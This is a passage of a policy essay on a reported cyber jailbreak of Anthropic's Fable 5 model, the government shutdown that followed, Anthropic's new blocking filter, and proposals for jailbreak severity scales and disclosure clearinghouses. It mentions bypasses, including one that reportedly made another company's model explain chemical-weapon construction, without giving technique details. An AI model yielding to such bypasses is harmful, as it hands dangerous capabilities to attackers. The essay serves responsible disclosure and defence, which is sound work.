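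Moussouris's confirmation is different because she reviewed the report but did not repeat the experiments. Willison (2026) quotes an article in The Atlantic in which she said that Anthropic wasn't paying her. But Anthropic chose her, and it could guess her opinion of these export controls because she had spent years arguing that such controls on security tools harm defenders. She and other security experts also signed an open letter against the controls. The others hadn't read the report, so their signatures are evidence about the value of such models to defenders, not about the bypass.

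Outsiders can't judge Amazon's record either, because nobody has published a list of its earlier warnings and how they turned out. Officials called Amazon a highly credible partner. It may have given them years of accurate security advice, which would have been some reason to take Jassy seriously.

### The new filter

Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. Flagged requests go to the older Opus 4.8 instead. Anthropic admits that the filter also flags harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but it hasn't said how much more often.

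Even a small increase in wrongly flagged requests could affect a lot of people. Suppose 10 of every million coding requests come from attackers using the technique, and the new filter stops all 10 but wrongly flags an extra 1% of the rest. It would then send about 10,000 more harmless requests to a weaker model, or 1,000 for every malicious request it stopped. That might be worthwhile if each attacker could otherwise have shut down a hospital, but it isn't if they can get the same help from Kimi K2.7.

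Moussouris had correctly predicted that blocking the technique would inconvenience defenders, though she had been too pessimistic about whether Anthropic could block it at all. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she argued that coding and debugging are defenders' daily work, and that most organisations will never qualify for access to Mythos.

Anthropic's decision to build the filter doesn't show that it had changed its mind about the danger. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, points out that open hostility with the administration could have hindered Anthropic's stock-market listing. The company also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, plus staff and computing power for joint research. A company that privately thought the bypass was trivial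 might have agreed to all of this to get its best model back on sale.

### What a deadline would have changed

Amazon told Anthropic about the bypass, but Jassy spoke with Bessent at most two days after Anthropic released the model. Amazon could have set Anthropic a deadline, as Project Zero does with software vendors, and told officials about it. Both companies also belong to the Frontier Model Forum, whose members have a mechanism for sharing information about threats from frontier AI.

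Anthropic had its new filter ready within 18 days of the order, so it might have missed a seven-day deadline starting on 11 June but would probably have met a 30-day one. Before the deadline, Amazon could have checked Anthropic's claim about other models, and CAISI could have run its own test. A deadline would also have made it much clearer whether Anthropic was refusing to act. With only hours to respond, Anthropic could say that it disputed the severity, and officials could call the same answer a refusal.

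Notifying a developer isn't enough, because the developer can ignore the warning. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) write that Barton-Cooper reported a universal jailbreak to Elon Musk's AI company in October 2025, with evidence that the company's model would explain how to build a chemical weapon, and received only an automated reply. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many developers, and he says that labs dispute the severity of even its findings and decide for themselves when to fix the problems.

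The government had a reasonable case for acting at once. The model was already in public use, and nobody could know how soon attackers would discover the same technique. Officials could restore the model if the shutdown proved to be a mistake, but they couldn't undo a successful attack on a bank or power grid. The British government's tests had confirmed that an earlier Mythos model could take over a small simulated company network, so the danger was real if the safeguards failed. Unnamed officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate and used export controls only as a last resort.

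Suppose each day Fable 5 stays online causes a loss of 20 if the bypass is as bad as officials feared, and each day offline causes a loss of 2. The government should shut the model down if it thinks the officials are more than 10% likely to be right. A warning that raised the probability to 18% would justify a shutdown. If a test then lowered it to 5%, the expected loss from keeping the model online would be 1 a day, so the government should let it return.

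This argument justifies a shutdown only for as long as a good test takes. Anthropic said on the first evening that GPT-5.5 could do the same things, and the government could have checked that over the weekend without anyone's permission. Anthropic's technical staff flew to Washington to meet officials, but the talks ended on 16 June without an agreement, and the controls stayed in place for another two weeks.

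Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the order might discourage labs from being open with the government about their models. The Decoder's *Amazon and five other companies reportedly triggered the government crackdown* partly accepts the view that Anthropic's own publicity about Mythos invited the order. Either way, a lab that finds a flaw in its own model now has more reason not to disclose it.

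### A common scale for jailbreaks

Anthropic and the administration had no agreed way to judge how serious a jailbreak was. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale it was developing with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

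CNAS had published its own proposal on 26 June, four days before Anthropic first outlined its criteria. The two have a lot in common.

| Question | Anthropic's draft | CNAS |
|---|---|---|
| What does the jailbreak provide that attackers couldn't already get? | Capability gain | Unlocks |
| How many kinds of task does it work on? | Breadth | Universality |
| How much effort does it take to turn it into an attack? | Ease of weaponisation | – |
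| Does it work in long conversations and when the model acts as an agent? | – | Depth |
| How easily can other people obtain it? | Discoverability | Diffusion |

In Anthropic's draft, a jailbreak that scores zero for capability gain is rated CJS-0 regardless of its other scores. If Anthropic's re-run was right, Amazon's finding would probably get that rating. Anthropic would then benefit from a rule it wrote, but CNAS also treats a jailbreak as less severe if it unlocks only what people can already get. Amazon, whose researchers found the bypass, is helping to draft Anthropic's scale. The draft also lets assessors raise a score if they think it understates the real risk, but not lower it.

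Anthropic illustrates an odd consequence of the rule with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that revealed Log4Shell before anyone knew about it would have been serious, but one that reveals it today scores zero because every security scanner detects it. This makes sense for a flaw that everyone can look up, but it works less well when the comparison is with another lab's model. Anthropic can call a bypass harmless because GPT-5.5 does the same thing, and OpenAI can then say the same about GPT-5.5 by pointing to Fable 5. Neither company would have a reason to fix its model first, even if hackers were using both.

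Barton-Cooper and Gleave support Anthropic's scale for scoring jailbreaks, but they point out that labs currently grade the jailbreaks of their own models and have a reason to grade them leniently. They want an independent clearinghouse to take in reports, score them, and tell the affected labs and the government at the same time. The finder would keep the details secret for a limited period. CNAS would give a similar job to CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each jailbreak and test it on models across the industry.

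Anthropic now lets researchers report possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5 without signing a confidentiality agreement, a change it could make without anyone else's approval. Researchers may tell other affected developers and may publish once they and Anthropic agree on the timing. The programme is unpaid and doesn't cover biological weapons, for which Anthropic still requires confidentiality.
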